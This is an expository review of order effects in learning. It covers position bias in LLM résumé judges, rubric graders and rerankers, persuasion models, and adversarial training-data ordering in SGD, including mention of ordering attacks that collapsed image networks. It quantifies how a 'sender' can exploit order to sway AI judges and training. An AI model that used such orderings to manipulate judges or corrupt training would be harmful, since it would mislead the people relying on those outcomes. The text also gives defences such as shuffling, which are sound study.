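Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs. They made weaker or stronger versions of a résumé by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. When comparing two versions, models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The paper reports a difference of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first, although some of these failures may have been ties, which the prompt allowed. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last.

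Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked four candidates at a time for jobs, loans or emergency care. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, as if one in nine candidates listed first had moved up one place. This small effect was still at least comparable to the largest effect of the candidates' apparent race or gender, which the audit was designed to measure.

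Some of the bias between equal options comes from forcing a choice. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao gave nine open models pairs of résumés that differed only in whether they included a section of additional information, such as community activities. When the models had to pick a winner, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. Minority applicants also appeared to be at a disadvantage when the models had to choose, but not when ties were allowed. But allowing ties doesn't solve the problem when one candidate is better, as Roy and colleagues' results show.

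### Longer lists

With more than two options, a sender has many more orders to choose from. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026), a question counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. As the number of options grows, worst-case accuracy falls as a share of average accuracy. Order effects also build up over a series of decisions.

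Accuracy alone can hide how much the order of options sways a model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers when the options in an American law-school admission test were shuffled. Their overall accuracy stayed about the same because roughly as many answers became right as became wrong. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers.

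A sender may not need to move the option they favour. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave two models questions with 20 options and had the model assess each option separately to identify the plausible ones. It then shuffled either the plausible options or the implausible ones, leaving the rest where they were.

| What moved | Qwen3-8B: answers changed | Gemma 4 12B: answers changed |
|---|---|---|
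| All 20 options | 17.8% | 11.0% |
| Only the plausible options | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Only the implausible options | 15.3% | 6.0% |

Rearranging only the options that the model had already ruled out changed about as many answers as rearranging the plausible ones. A simple preference for certain positions can't explain the changes in the first case, because the plausible options kept their positions and letters.

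Search engines can use language models to reorder a list of results by relevance. According to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), these models do worse when the relevant passages don't start in first place, even after training on shuffled lists. Results that the initial search puts at the top therefore have an advantage in the reordering.

The order of the scoring rubric can also affect which answer a judge ranks first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared rankings made with the rubric in a fixed order to rankings that balanced the order. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in that study, the top-ranked answer changed for 21% to 38% of prompts. Someone who writes the rubric could therefore influence which answer wins by choosing the rubric's order.

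### The order of worked examples

Prompts often include a few solved examples, and their order can affect how well the model does the task. This effect is separate from favouring one of the options. *Order Matters* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which good orders of the same examples brought models close to the best results then known, while bad orders left them near chance. The tasks included judging the sentiment of sentences and sorting news articles by topic.

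Later studies still find an order effect in small models. *PEARL* (2025) gave Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, two worked examples on each of four tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 64.1 on average across the orders and 58.1 in the worst order. On the most sensitive task, the scores were 54.6 and 41.8. *OptiSeq* (2025) reports a case where Llama 3 8B answered correctly in only one of the six possible orders of three examples.

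These cases may not be typical, since reordering the worked examples usually made little difference in Chlon and colleagues' multiple-choice test. All these results come from older or fairly small models, so the swings seen in 2022 may not occur in the strongest models of 2026.

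## How much can a persuader gain by choosing the order?

A sender who knows a learner's position weights can work out the best order and how much it achieves. Suppose the final belief is a weighted sum, with weight *w*<sub>0</sub> on the starting belief *b*<sub>0</sub> and fixed weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub> on the items:

$$b = w_0 b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i$$

Take any order in which a heavier position *i* holds a less favourable item than a lighter position *j*. Swapping those two items changes the final belief by

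$$(w_i - w_j)(s_j - s_i)$$

Both factors are positive, so the swap always helps the sender, and an order that allows such a swap can't be the best. The best order therefore has the most favourable item in the heaviest position, the next most favourable in the next heaviest, and so on. This is the rearrangement inequality. By the same argument, the opposite arrangement is the worst.

In a random order, every position holds an average item on average. The sender's gain over a random order is therefore

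$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - \bar{w})(s_i - \bar{s})$$

where the bars denote averages. The gain is zero if all the weights are equal or all the items are equally favourable.

Suppose the items have values 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the learner starts at 0.5. The table compares the halfway learner from the first section, whose weights are 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, with a learner who has the same weights in reverse.

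| Order of the items | Learner with recency | Learner with primacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.744 | 0.425 |
| Random order, on average | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.744 |

The right order gains the sender 15 percentage points and the wrong one loses 17, so a sender who doesn't know which kind of learner they face would do slightly better on average to shuffle the items than to sort them. Choosing the wrong order is a risk with language models, some of which show primacy on one task and recency on another.

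### An agent who misreads contrary evidence

The swapping argument assumes that an item's effect doesn't depend on what came before it. In *First Impressions Matter: A Model of Confirmatory Bias* (1999), the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag describe an agent whose reading of new evidence does depend on earlier evidence. One of two hypotheses, A or B, is true, and the agent starts out considering them equally likely. Signals arrive one at a time, and each points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the agent currently favours, the agent has probability *q* of misreading it as support for that hypothesis. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the signals as it reads them, without realising that it misread any.

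Suppose A is true but the agent favours B. A signal for A arrives with probability θ, and the agent reads it correctly with probability 1 − *q*. The agent's belief therefore moves towards the truth with probability θ(1 − *q*) and away from it otherwise. If θ(1 − *q*) is less than one half, the belief tends to drift further from the truth, and there is some chance that it never comes back. Rearranging gives the condition for lasting error:

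$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

The threshold is one sixth when signals are 60% accurate, one third (1 − 1/1.5) when they are 75% accurate, and about 0.44 when they are 90% accurate. More accurate evidence therefore gives some protection, but if the first signal is misleading, an agent who misreads more than half of all contrary signals can get stuck however accurate the evidence is.

With 75% accuracy and *q* = 1/2, an agent who favours the wrong hypothesis by one signal moves back towards even odds with probability 0.375 and further away with probability 0.625. By a standard result about random walks, the chance of ever returning to even odds is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. If the agent favours the wrong hypothesis by two signals, the chance is 0.6², and so on. The table shows how the first signals affect the chance that the agent ends up permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis.

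| First signals | Chance of permanent error |
|---|---|
| Left to chance | 13% |
| One correct | 2% |
| One misleading | 48% |
| Two misleading | 69% |
| Three misleading | 81% |

Moving two or three misleading signals to the front of a long stream hardly changes the mix of the signals that follow, so these figures are close to what a sender could achieve by reordering alone.

Order also has a large effect when the sequence is short. If the same agent receives three signals for hypothesis A and three for hypothesis B, its final belief in A averages about 0.10 when the B signals come first and about 0.90 when the A signals come first. A Bayesian would end at 0.5 in both cases.

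Below the threshold, the agent eventually finds the truth, but it can take a long time. With *q* = 0.3, each new signal moves the belief towards the truth by only 0.05 signals on average. Three misleading signals at the start then take about sixty more to undo, which may be too late if the agent has to decide sooner.

This agent shows primacy, whereas people who judge evidence item by item usually show recency. The difference may depend on how ambiguous the evidence is. People are unlikely to mistake an orange card for a blue one, but an ambiguous remark by a witness is easier to misread.

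### Early reports decide whom people trust

People often have to judge a source and its claims at the same time. In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng describe a mistake called *pre-screening*. A pre-screener first uses an expert's reports to revise their view of the expert's credibility, then uses that revised view to decide how much weight to give the same reports, which counts the reports twice.

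A simplified version shows why this matters to a sender. Suppose each of two sources is either reliable (90% accurate) or useless (50% accurate), and a listener considers both possibilities equally likely. The first source reports three times that A is true, and then the second reports three times that B is true. After each report, the pre-screener updates their trust in the source, then uses that updated trust to revise their belief.

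| | Pre-screener | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in A after the first source's reports | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Belief in A after all six reports | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Final trust in the first source | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Final trust in the second source | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The Bayesian treats the two sources alike and trusts both a little less because they disagree. The pre-screener decides the second source is useless because it contradicts what they already believe. By its third report, the second source changes the pre-screener's belief by less than half a percentage point. Reversing the order of the sources would reverse the conclusion. This fits Hsiaw and Cheng's predictions that first impressions of credibility lead to lasting disagreement and that trust is hard to restore in someone who has too little of it.

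Some experimental evidence suggests that first impressions affect trust. In *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment on online financial advice and paid participants according to their choices. Participants were more likely to follow advisers who gave good advice before bad. In a companion paper, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, the same researchers combined new experimental data with a model of learning and concluded that first impressions and confirmation bias have a significant economic impact on the market for financial advice. An adviser could exploit this by starting with easy questions, where clients can tell that the advice is good, and leaving self-serving advice until later.

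People can also misplace their trust without anyone choosing the order of evidence. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model people who judge sources by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can grow into large differences in whom people trust. A sender who reaches people early might be able to introduce such a bias.

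### When people see choices instead of evidence

Even perfect Bayesians can reach conclusions that depend on order if they see only what earlier people chose and not why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses people who decide one after another, each knowing a private signal and all the previous choices.

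Suppose people take turns choosing between two restaurants, and each has a private signal that points to the better one with 75% accuracy. People whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal. If the first two people choose the same restaurant, the third can infer two signals in its favour. These outweigh a single contrary signal, so the third person chooses that restaurant regardless of their own signal. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third person's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that, a pattern called an *information cascade*.

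If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The probability of a cascade on the worse restaurant is therefore 0.25²/(0.25² + 0.75²), or 10%. If a hundred people pooled their signals, they would almost never choose the worse restaurant.

Among a hundred people, about 25 have misleading signals. A sender who arranges the queue can get all hundred to choose the worse restaurant by putting two of those people at the front. Only the first two signals affect anyone's choice. This doesn't contradict the proof that order cancels in Bayes' rule, because that proof assumes the learner sees all the evidence, and here the later signals stay hidden.

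*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, stresses that cascades are also fragile. In this example, the choices of ten thousand people still reveal only two signals' worth of evidence. If a public report as strong as one private signal contradicted the crowd's choice, the next person whose own signal also contradicted it would have evenly balanced evidence, and would follow their own signal instead of the crowd. A sender who starts a cascade therefore has to keep even weak contrary evidence from becoming public.

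### When the learner expects the best evidence first

The people in the queue assume that nobody arranged it. Knowing that the sender chose the order makes no difference to a Bayesian who sees all the evidence, unless the sender's choice reveals something more about the truth. This knowledge matters a great deal to a learner who stops early.

Suppose a sender draws three cards from one of the two decks with 80% accurate signals and always shows the blue cards first, to make Deck A seem more likely. The reader looks at only two cards. A naive reader treats them as two random draws, while a suspicious reader knows how the sender orders the cards and accounts for it using Bayes' rule. From two blue cards, the suspicious reader infers only that at least two of the three were blue, and from a blue and an orange, that exactly one was.

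| Cards seen | How often | Naive belief in Deck A | Suspicious belief in Deck A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 50% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Blue, orange | 24% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Orange, orange | 26% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The sender raises the naive reader's average belief by 11 percentage points but leaves the suspicious reader's average unchanged. No rule for choosing the order can change a reader's average belief if the reader knows the rule.

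Suspicion prevents the sender from misleading the reader on average, but a sender who cares about the reader's decision can still gain from choosing the order. Suppose the reader will bet on Deck A only if their belief is at least 0.85. With shuffled cards, the first two are both blue 34% of the time. Putting blue cards first raises this to 50%, and even the suspicious reader's belief of 0.90 is high enough to bet, so the sender gets more bets.

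A sender facing a suspicious reader also can't easily stop sorting the cards. If the sender shuffled two blue cards and one orange card without telling the reader, the reader would often see one of each colour and wrongly conclude that there was only one blue card.

### Releasing evidence in stages

Economists study this kind of influence as *Bayesian persuasion*, following a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must disclose the result to a judge, who convicts if guilt seems at least 50% likely. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the "guilty" results are then correct, which is just enough for conviction, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing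 exactly how the investigation works and reasoning correctly.

Splitting the investigation into stages doesn't help the prosecutor if the judge is Bayesian. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, explain that a single investigation can always produce the same final beliefs, with the same probabilities, as any series of investigations.

Judges who make mistakes aren't necessarily easier to persuade. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) point out that a prosecutor does worst with a judge who never changes their mind and best with one who believes anything. They prove that, within a large class of updating rules that includes Bayes' rule, no rule is easier to exploit than another in every situation. Their analysis covers a single round of persuasion, and later work adds more.

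One common way to model mistakes, due to David Grether, works with the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log \text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \alpha \log \text{odds}_{\text{old}} + \beta \log (\text{Bayes factor})$$

For a Bayesian, α = β = 1. In general, the *i*-th of *n* items has weight βα<sup>n−i</sup>, so the best-order result from the start of this section applies to the items' log-likelihood ratios. The sender should put the best items last if α is below 1, because old evidence then loses weight, and first if α is above 1, because it then gains weight.

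*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) proves that a second stage helps the prosecutor if the judge gives too little weight to their prior belief (α below 1), a mistake known as *base-rate neglect*. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and 30% of defendants guilty, the paper's formulas give a conviction rate of 76% for the best single investigation. If the prosecutor first presents a report that contains no information, the rate rises to 87%, because the judge updates anyway and their belief in guilt rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The starting belief is in effect the earliest item in the sequence, and each new report reduces its weight.

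Kobayashi also concludes that two stages make the prosecutor worse off if α is above 1, but the prosecutor can avoid this loss. With α = 2, the conviction rate drops from 43% to 32% if the prosecutor holds all the information back until the second stage. It stays at 43% if the prosecutor runs the best single investigation first and follows it with an empty report, because a judge whose belief is exactly one half keeps that belief.

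### Stopping and repeating are worth more than order

Azrieli and Das study a more cautious learner, who moves only part of the way from their old belief to the correct Bayesian one. Suppose the learner moves halfway, starts at 0.5 and receives two conflicting signals with 75% accuracy. The final belief is 0.491 if the favourable signal comes first and 0.509 if it comes last, so reordering them gains the sender less than two percentage points.

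The sender can gain more by deciding what to do next after seeing each result. Suppose the sender wants to maximize the learner's average belief in a hypothesis that is true half the time.

| Sender's strategy | Average final belief |
|---|---|
| Any single report | 0.500 |
| Reveal the truth, then reveal it once more if it is favourable | 0.563 |
| Reveal the truth, then keep repeating it if it is favourable | 0.625 |
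| Start with a noisy report, then do the same if it is favourable | 0.635 |
| Upper limit for any strategy | 0.750 |

After one conclusive report that the hypothesis is false, this learner still gives it a probability of 0.25, and the sender stops there. After one conclusive report that it is true, the learner gives it only 0.75, so the sender continues. The upper limit arises because, as under Bayes' rule, evidence can't raise this cautious learner's average belief in a false hypothesis. The learner's average belief can therefore be at most 0.5 when the hypothesis is false and 1 when it is true.

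Azrieli and Das also consider a prosecutor who faces a cautious judge when 25% of defendants are guilty. With the best single investigation, the prosecutor can get a third of defendants convicted, compared with half if the judge were Bayesian. But even after conclusive proof of innocence, the cautious judge still thinks there is a 12.5% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can then keep running unreliable tests in the hope of getting several false positives in a row. Azrieli and Das prove that the prosecutor can always gain something this way, though the conviction rate can't exceed 62.5%.

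Kobayashi worked through an example with a similar judge and found the opposite, that a second stage hurts the prosecutor. The two results are compatible because Kobayashi assumes a fixed first investigation that reveals only part of the information, while Azrieli and Das let the prosecutor choose every stage and decide when to stop.

Disguised repetition can give a persuader even more influence than choosing the order. Azrieli and Das describe a model by Levy and colleagues in which the learner treats related reports as if they were independent. The order of the reports makes no difference to this learner, but a sender can make them believe almost anything by sending enough reports that are related in carefully chosen ways. An auditor who has to choose between checking for duplicates and checking the order should probably start with duplicates.

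All these calculations assume that the sender knows how the learner updates. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) includes an example in which the sender mistakes a biased receiver for a Bayesian and aims for a belief just high enough to change a Bayesian's decision. The biased receiver makes the same choice whichever signal arrives, so the sender gains nothing. In other examples, the sender's knowledge of the bias can leave the receiver better or worse off.

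The models also assume that a learner's current belief sums up everything they have seen so far. This was not true of Sarnoff's card players, so real gains may differ considerably from the calculated ones.

### Ballots, reading lists and courts

Elections provide some of the best field evidence on order, because some places randomise the order of names on the ballot. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai studied California elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first clearly helped only minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, it helped everyone and may have changed the winner in about 9% of races. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that candidates listed first in California's city council and school board elections won 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have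 without an order effect.

Order also affects what experts read. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues studied a weekly email that lists new economics working papers in an essentially random order. Papers at the top were about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. A natural explanation is that some readers stop early, and this kind of order effect can occur even if no one misjudges the evidence they see.

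In court, the order of cases can matter as well as the order of evidence. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found in 2016 that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. He (2019) cites this research in discussing the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken expectation that independent events will soon reverse, such as expecting tails after a run of heads. A lawyer who could choose a client's place in the schedule would therefore prefer the case to be heard right after a rejection.

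These effects are mostly a few percentage points, much smaller than the largest effects in the models. They also come from the order of candidates, papers and cases, so they don't measure how much a sender could gain by arranging the evidence on a single question. The ballot results suggest that gains may be larger when people have little other information, since order mattered most for voters in that position.

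## Which learners are provably protected against reordering?

A learner is immune to reordering if it keeps only a summary that comes out the same in every order, such as a count or a sum. Someone who tallies blue and orange cards and forms a belief from the final tally will reach the same belief whatever order the cards arrive in. Least-squares regression, which fits a line to data, is also immune because it needs only a few totals. This guarantee holds for any data, but it covers only the conclusion reached after every item has arrived. A sender can still withhold items, repeat them or force an early decision.

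Full-batch gradient descent gives neural networks the same protection. It computes each update from the whole training set, so the order of the examples makes no difference, apart from tiny rounding errors. The drawback is that each update takes a full pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, SGD with batches of 100 makes 500 updates in one pass.

### Biased learners that ignore order

A learner can ignore order and still be wrong. Cripps (2019), in *Divisible Updating*, calls a rule *divisible* if processing evidence in pieces leads to the same belief as processing it all at once. He adds three further conditions: uninformative evidence changes nothing, the names of the signals don't matter, and suitable evidence can produce any belief short of certainty. A rule meets all four conditions if and only if it works in three steps:

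1. Convert the current belief *b* into a "shadow" belief *F*(*b*), where *F* is a fixed one-to-one function.
2. Update the shadow belief by Bayes' rule.
3. Convert the result back with the inverse of *F*.

When a second item arrives, step 1 undoes the previous step 3. The shadow belief therefore goes through an unbroken series of Bayesian updates, and the result does not depend on the order of the items.

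One such rule raises every Bayes factor to a fixed power. The cards that are 80% accurate each have a Bayes factor of 4, so the correct belief after two blues and an orange is 0.80. A learner who uses a power of one half counts each card as a factor of 2, which gives odds of 2 and a belief of 0.67. A learner who uses a power of 2 reaches a belief of 0.94. Both learners misjudge the evidence, but a sender can't change either belief by rearranging the cards.

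The cautious learner that Azrieli and Das studied, who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian belief, is not divisible. Cripps illustrates this with someone waiting for a bus. Suppose the chance that no bus comes in a given period is 0.4 if the service is good and 0.8 if it is bad. A learner who starts with a belief of 0.5 that the service is good, and moves halfway to the Bayesian belief after each period, ends at 0.17 after five periods without a bus. The same learner ends at 0.27 after learning about all five at once. The bus company would therefore do better to deliver all the bad news in one announcement. With a divisible learner, neither the order of the evidence nor how it is grouped would matter.

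An earlier version of the paper, Cripps (2018), also proves that divisible learners eventually find the truth if the signals are informative, *F* is continuous, the learner ruled nothing out at the start, and *F* leaves certainty unchanged. Rabin and Schrag's agent, by contrast, can remain wrong forever. Divisible learners can also fail to find the truth without these conditions. For example, if *F* swaps the probabilities of two hypotheses, the order of evidence still has no effect, but the learner becomes more confident in whichever hypothesis the evidence contradicts.

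Extra information can also hurt a divisible learner, as *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes. Suppose a bet is worth taking only if the probability of winning is at least 0.65. After seeing one blue card that is 60% accurate, a learner who squares Bayes factors puts the probability at 0.69 and takes the bet, although the correct probability is 0.60. The learner would have declined the bet without the card.

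A weaker form of order independence offers little protection, because it doesn't cover conflicting items, which are the ones a sender would want to rearrange. Under the rules in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, order makes no difference only when the items neither reinforce nor contradict each other, and learners who follow these rules are susceptible to recency bias.

### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey conditioning

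Bayes' rule assumes that the learner is certain of what they observed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for vaguer experiences, such as a glimpse in poor light. The experience sets new probabilities *e*<sub>i</sub> for a set of mutually exclusive possibilities *E*<sub>i</sub>, and the learner keeps their old beliefs about what follows from each one:

$$q(A) = \sum_i e_i\, p(A \mid E_i)$$

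The result of this rule can depend on the order of the evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) points to the simplest case, contradictory evidence about the same thing. If one observation sets the probability of rain to 0.8 and another sets it to 0.3, the learner ends up with whichever value came last.

Order can matter even if the two experiences concern different things. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* corrects a numerical example of Jeffrey's. In a concrete version, a witness assigns probability 0.3 to a stranger being tall, 0.5 to the stranger wearing red, and 0.1 to both. One glimpse sets the probability of "tall" to 0.5, and another sets the probability of "red" to 0.5.

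| Order of the glimpses | Final belief in "tall" | Final belief in "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Height, then colour | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Colour, then height | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two updates give the same result in either order only if neither changes the probabilities that the other concerns.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, argues that it isn't, because the example misdescribes what the witness learned. A final probability of 0.5 reflects what the witness knew beforehand as well as the glimpse, so a Bayes factor represents the glimpse better. In the first row of the table, the height glimpse multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the colour glimpse by 23/19. Applying the same two factors in reverse order gives the same final beliefs.

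Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends the rule differently, arguing that swapping the numbers doesn't swap the experiences that produced them. In the first row of the table, the glimpse of colour raises the probability of "red" from 0.45 to 0.5, while in the second the probability stays at 0.5. The glimpses must therefore differ, so the two rows don't describe the same experiences in a different order. Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that if Lange is right, the rule is still defective, because its inputs are not the kind of information whose order ought to be irrelevant.

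Wagner's answer is more useful to someone facing a sender because it explains how to avoid the order effect. A learner who treats each report as a new probability to adopt gives all the weight to the last report. A learner who instead starts at even odds and treats forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3 as independent evidence, with Bayes factors of 4 and 3/7, ends with a belief of 0.63 in either order. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) describes Jeffrey's rule as suited to correcting a belief and Judea Pearl's rule, which unlike Jeffrey's gives the same result in any order, as suited to improving one. If a report corrects and replaces earlier information, the learner should adopt the most recent one.

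### How much a hostile order can slow SGD

SGD depends on order, but the harm a bad order can do is limited for *convex* problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. The strongest results also assume that the average loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction, and that no example's loss has curvature above some limit *L*. The *condition number* κ = *L*/μ measures how unevenly the loss can curve in different directions.

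The table shows how the error (excess training loss) shrinks after *K* epochs on *n* examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. It assumes convex losses, a suitably chosen constant step size and, for the three permutation methods, more epochs than the condition number.

| Order | Error | With *n* = 1,000 and *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible order | 1/*K*² | 1/10,000 |
| Independent random draws, with repeats | 1/(*nK*) | 1/100,000 |
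| Random reshuffling every epoch | 1/(*nK*²) | 1/10,000,000 |
| Best known ordering method | 1/(*n*²*K*²) | 1/10,000,000,000 |

*Incremental Gradient Descent with Small Epoch Counts is Surprisingly Slow* (Kim, Cha and Yun, 2025) gives the worst-case rate, which holds even if the attacker chooses a new permutation every epoch. This rate can't be improved in general, because some problems converge that slowly under a bad fixed order. *Random Reshuffling* (Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik, 2020) proves that shuffling once and keeping that order is enough to get the 1/(*nK*²) rate. *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (2019) shows that reshuffling every epoch can converge even faster on some problems, such as those with quadratic losses.

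Mishchenko and colleagues' bound for a fixed, possibly adversarial order helps to explain why learning continues. If every example's loss is strongly convex and the step size γ is at most 1/*L*, then after *K* epochs

$$\|x_K - x_*\|^2 \le (1-\gamma\mu)^{nK}\,\|x_0 - x_*\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 L n^2 \sigma_*^2}{\mu}$$

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the starting point and *x*<sub>*</sub> is the best solution. The first term is the remaining influence of the starting point, which fades whatever the order. The second term bounds the error that the order can cause. It depends on σ<sub>*</sub>², which measures how much the examples' gradients differ at the best solution and is zero if that solution is best for every example. The second term also shrinks with the square of the step size. Every example appears once per epoch, so if the parameters hardly move during the epoch, the updates add up to nearly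 the same total in any order.

For example, suppose a fixed-fraction learner receives 500 zeros followed by 500 ones in each epoch, so the best answer is 0.5.

| Fraction moved per signal | Belief it settles at | Epochs to remove 99% of the starting error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.51 | 47 |

With large steps, the sender controls the answer however long training lasts. Between the last two rows, the number of epochs rises about tenfold, the distance from 0.5 falls tenfold and the squared error falls a hundredfold, which is the 1/*K*² rate. With random reshuffling and a fraction of 0.001, the learner would typically end within about 0.003 of the right answer.

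If the training steps are small enough, a hostile order can slow learning but not prevent it. Matching the error that random reshuffling achieves would take about √*n* times as many epochs. For 50,000 examples trained one at a time, that is about 224 times as many, which would in effect stop the training.

Shuffling does not meaningfully slow convergence. Earlier proofs that random reshuffling beats independent random draws required tiny steps or many epochs. *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2026) proves that on smooth convex problems, reshuffling's guaranteed rate is never worse than that of independent draws, apart from constants, for any reasonable step size and number of epochs. *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2015) shows that, under its assumptions, even an unlucky shuffle does no worse than the worst-case bound for a fixed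 order, and this bound would still hold if an attacker had picked the random seed.

### Why deep networks can still collapse

The attacks of Shumailov and colleagues left image networks close to random guessing. That is consistent with these results, because deep networks break most of the results' assumptions. Their losses aren't convex, their condition numbers are usually large, and their developers train them for few epochs with large steps. Many developers also use Adam or momentum instead of plain SGD.

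Kim and colleagues show how much two of these assumptions matter together. Suppose the average loss is still strongly convex, but the losses on individual examples needn't be convex, and there are fewer epochs than the condition number. For some problems, the error under a bad order is then at least proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{2nK}\right)^{n}$$

With 1,000 examples and a condition number of 100, this factor is about 150 after ten epochs and about 21,000 after five. The analysis shows that order can cause severe harm even when the overall problem has a single best solution, though it does not cover neural networks.

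The theorems also treat each example's loss as a fixed function. Networks with *batch normalisation*, including standard ResNets, rescale their internal values using averages over the current batch, so an example's loss depends on which others share its batch. This may partly explain why regrouping did so much damage. Finally, the bounds cover only training loss, so a network can satisfy them and still do badly on new data, as the attacked networks that memorised their training sets did.

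### Orders that beat random shuffling

*GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) describes a method for finding better training orders than random ones. It subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient and looks for an order that keeps the running total of these differences small. If the total is far from zero, the network has spent part of the epoch moving in a direction that the full dataset doesn't support.

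GraB gives each example a plus or minus sign in turn, choosing signs that keep the signed total small. The next epoch starts with the plus examples in their existing order and ends with the minus examples in reverse. Suppose eight sorted examples have differences of 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, so the running total reaches 4. If the signs alternate, the new order is 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, and the total stays within 2 of zero. A second round of alternating signs gives 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, and the total stays within 1 of zero.

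A simpler method picks whichever example brings the total closest to zero at each step. Lu and colleagues point out that this greedy method can do much worse than shuffling, because the total can grow in proportion to *n* instead of √*n*. GraB avoids this problem and needs little extra memory, because it uses each gradient as it arrives instead of storing them all. In their experiments on images and text, GraB beat random reshuffling in training and validation.

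*Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (Cha, Lee and Yun, 2023) proves that no way of choosing permutations can improve on GraB's 1/(*n*²*K*²) rate in general. For strongly convex problems, the best order is therefore better than random reshuffling by a factor of about *n*, and the worst order is worse by about the same factor. But in the experiments on deep networks, curricula produced small gains and attacks caused enormous losses. GraB alone isn't a defence, because an attacker who controls the code that delivers the data can ignore the order GraB chooses.

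### Forgetting in a sequence of tasks

Sometimes a learner finishes one task before starting the next, and the sender chooses the order of the tasks. In 2022 Itay Evron and colleagues analysed this for linear models with enough parameters to solve every task at once, measuring forgetting as the average squared error on earlier tasks. Training such a model fully on a task moves it to the nearest solution of that task.

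When tasks come in an arbitrary order without repetition, forgetting can come as close as one likes to the maximum. For example, a model might have two parameters, with the solutions to each task forming a line and all the lines crossing at one point, the shared solution. After the first task, the model is one unit from that point. Each later task's line is turned by one more degree, a gradual order that looks like a sensible curriculum. After 90 turns, the model is still 0.99 units away and the current task's line is at right angles to the first, so the model has forgotten 97% of what it could forget about the first task. If it had gone straight from the first task to the last, it would have landed on the shared solution. Shuffling all 91 tasks would typically bring it within a millionth of a unit of that solution.

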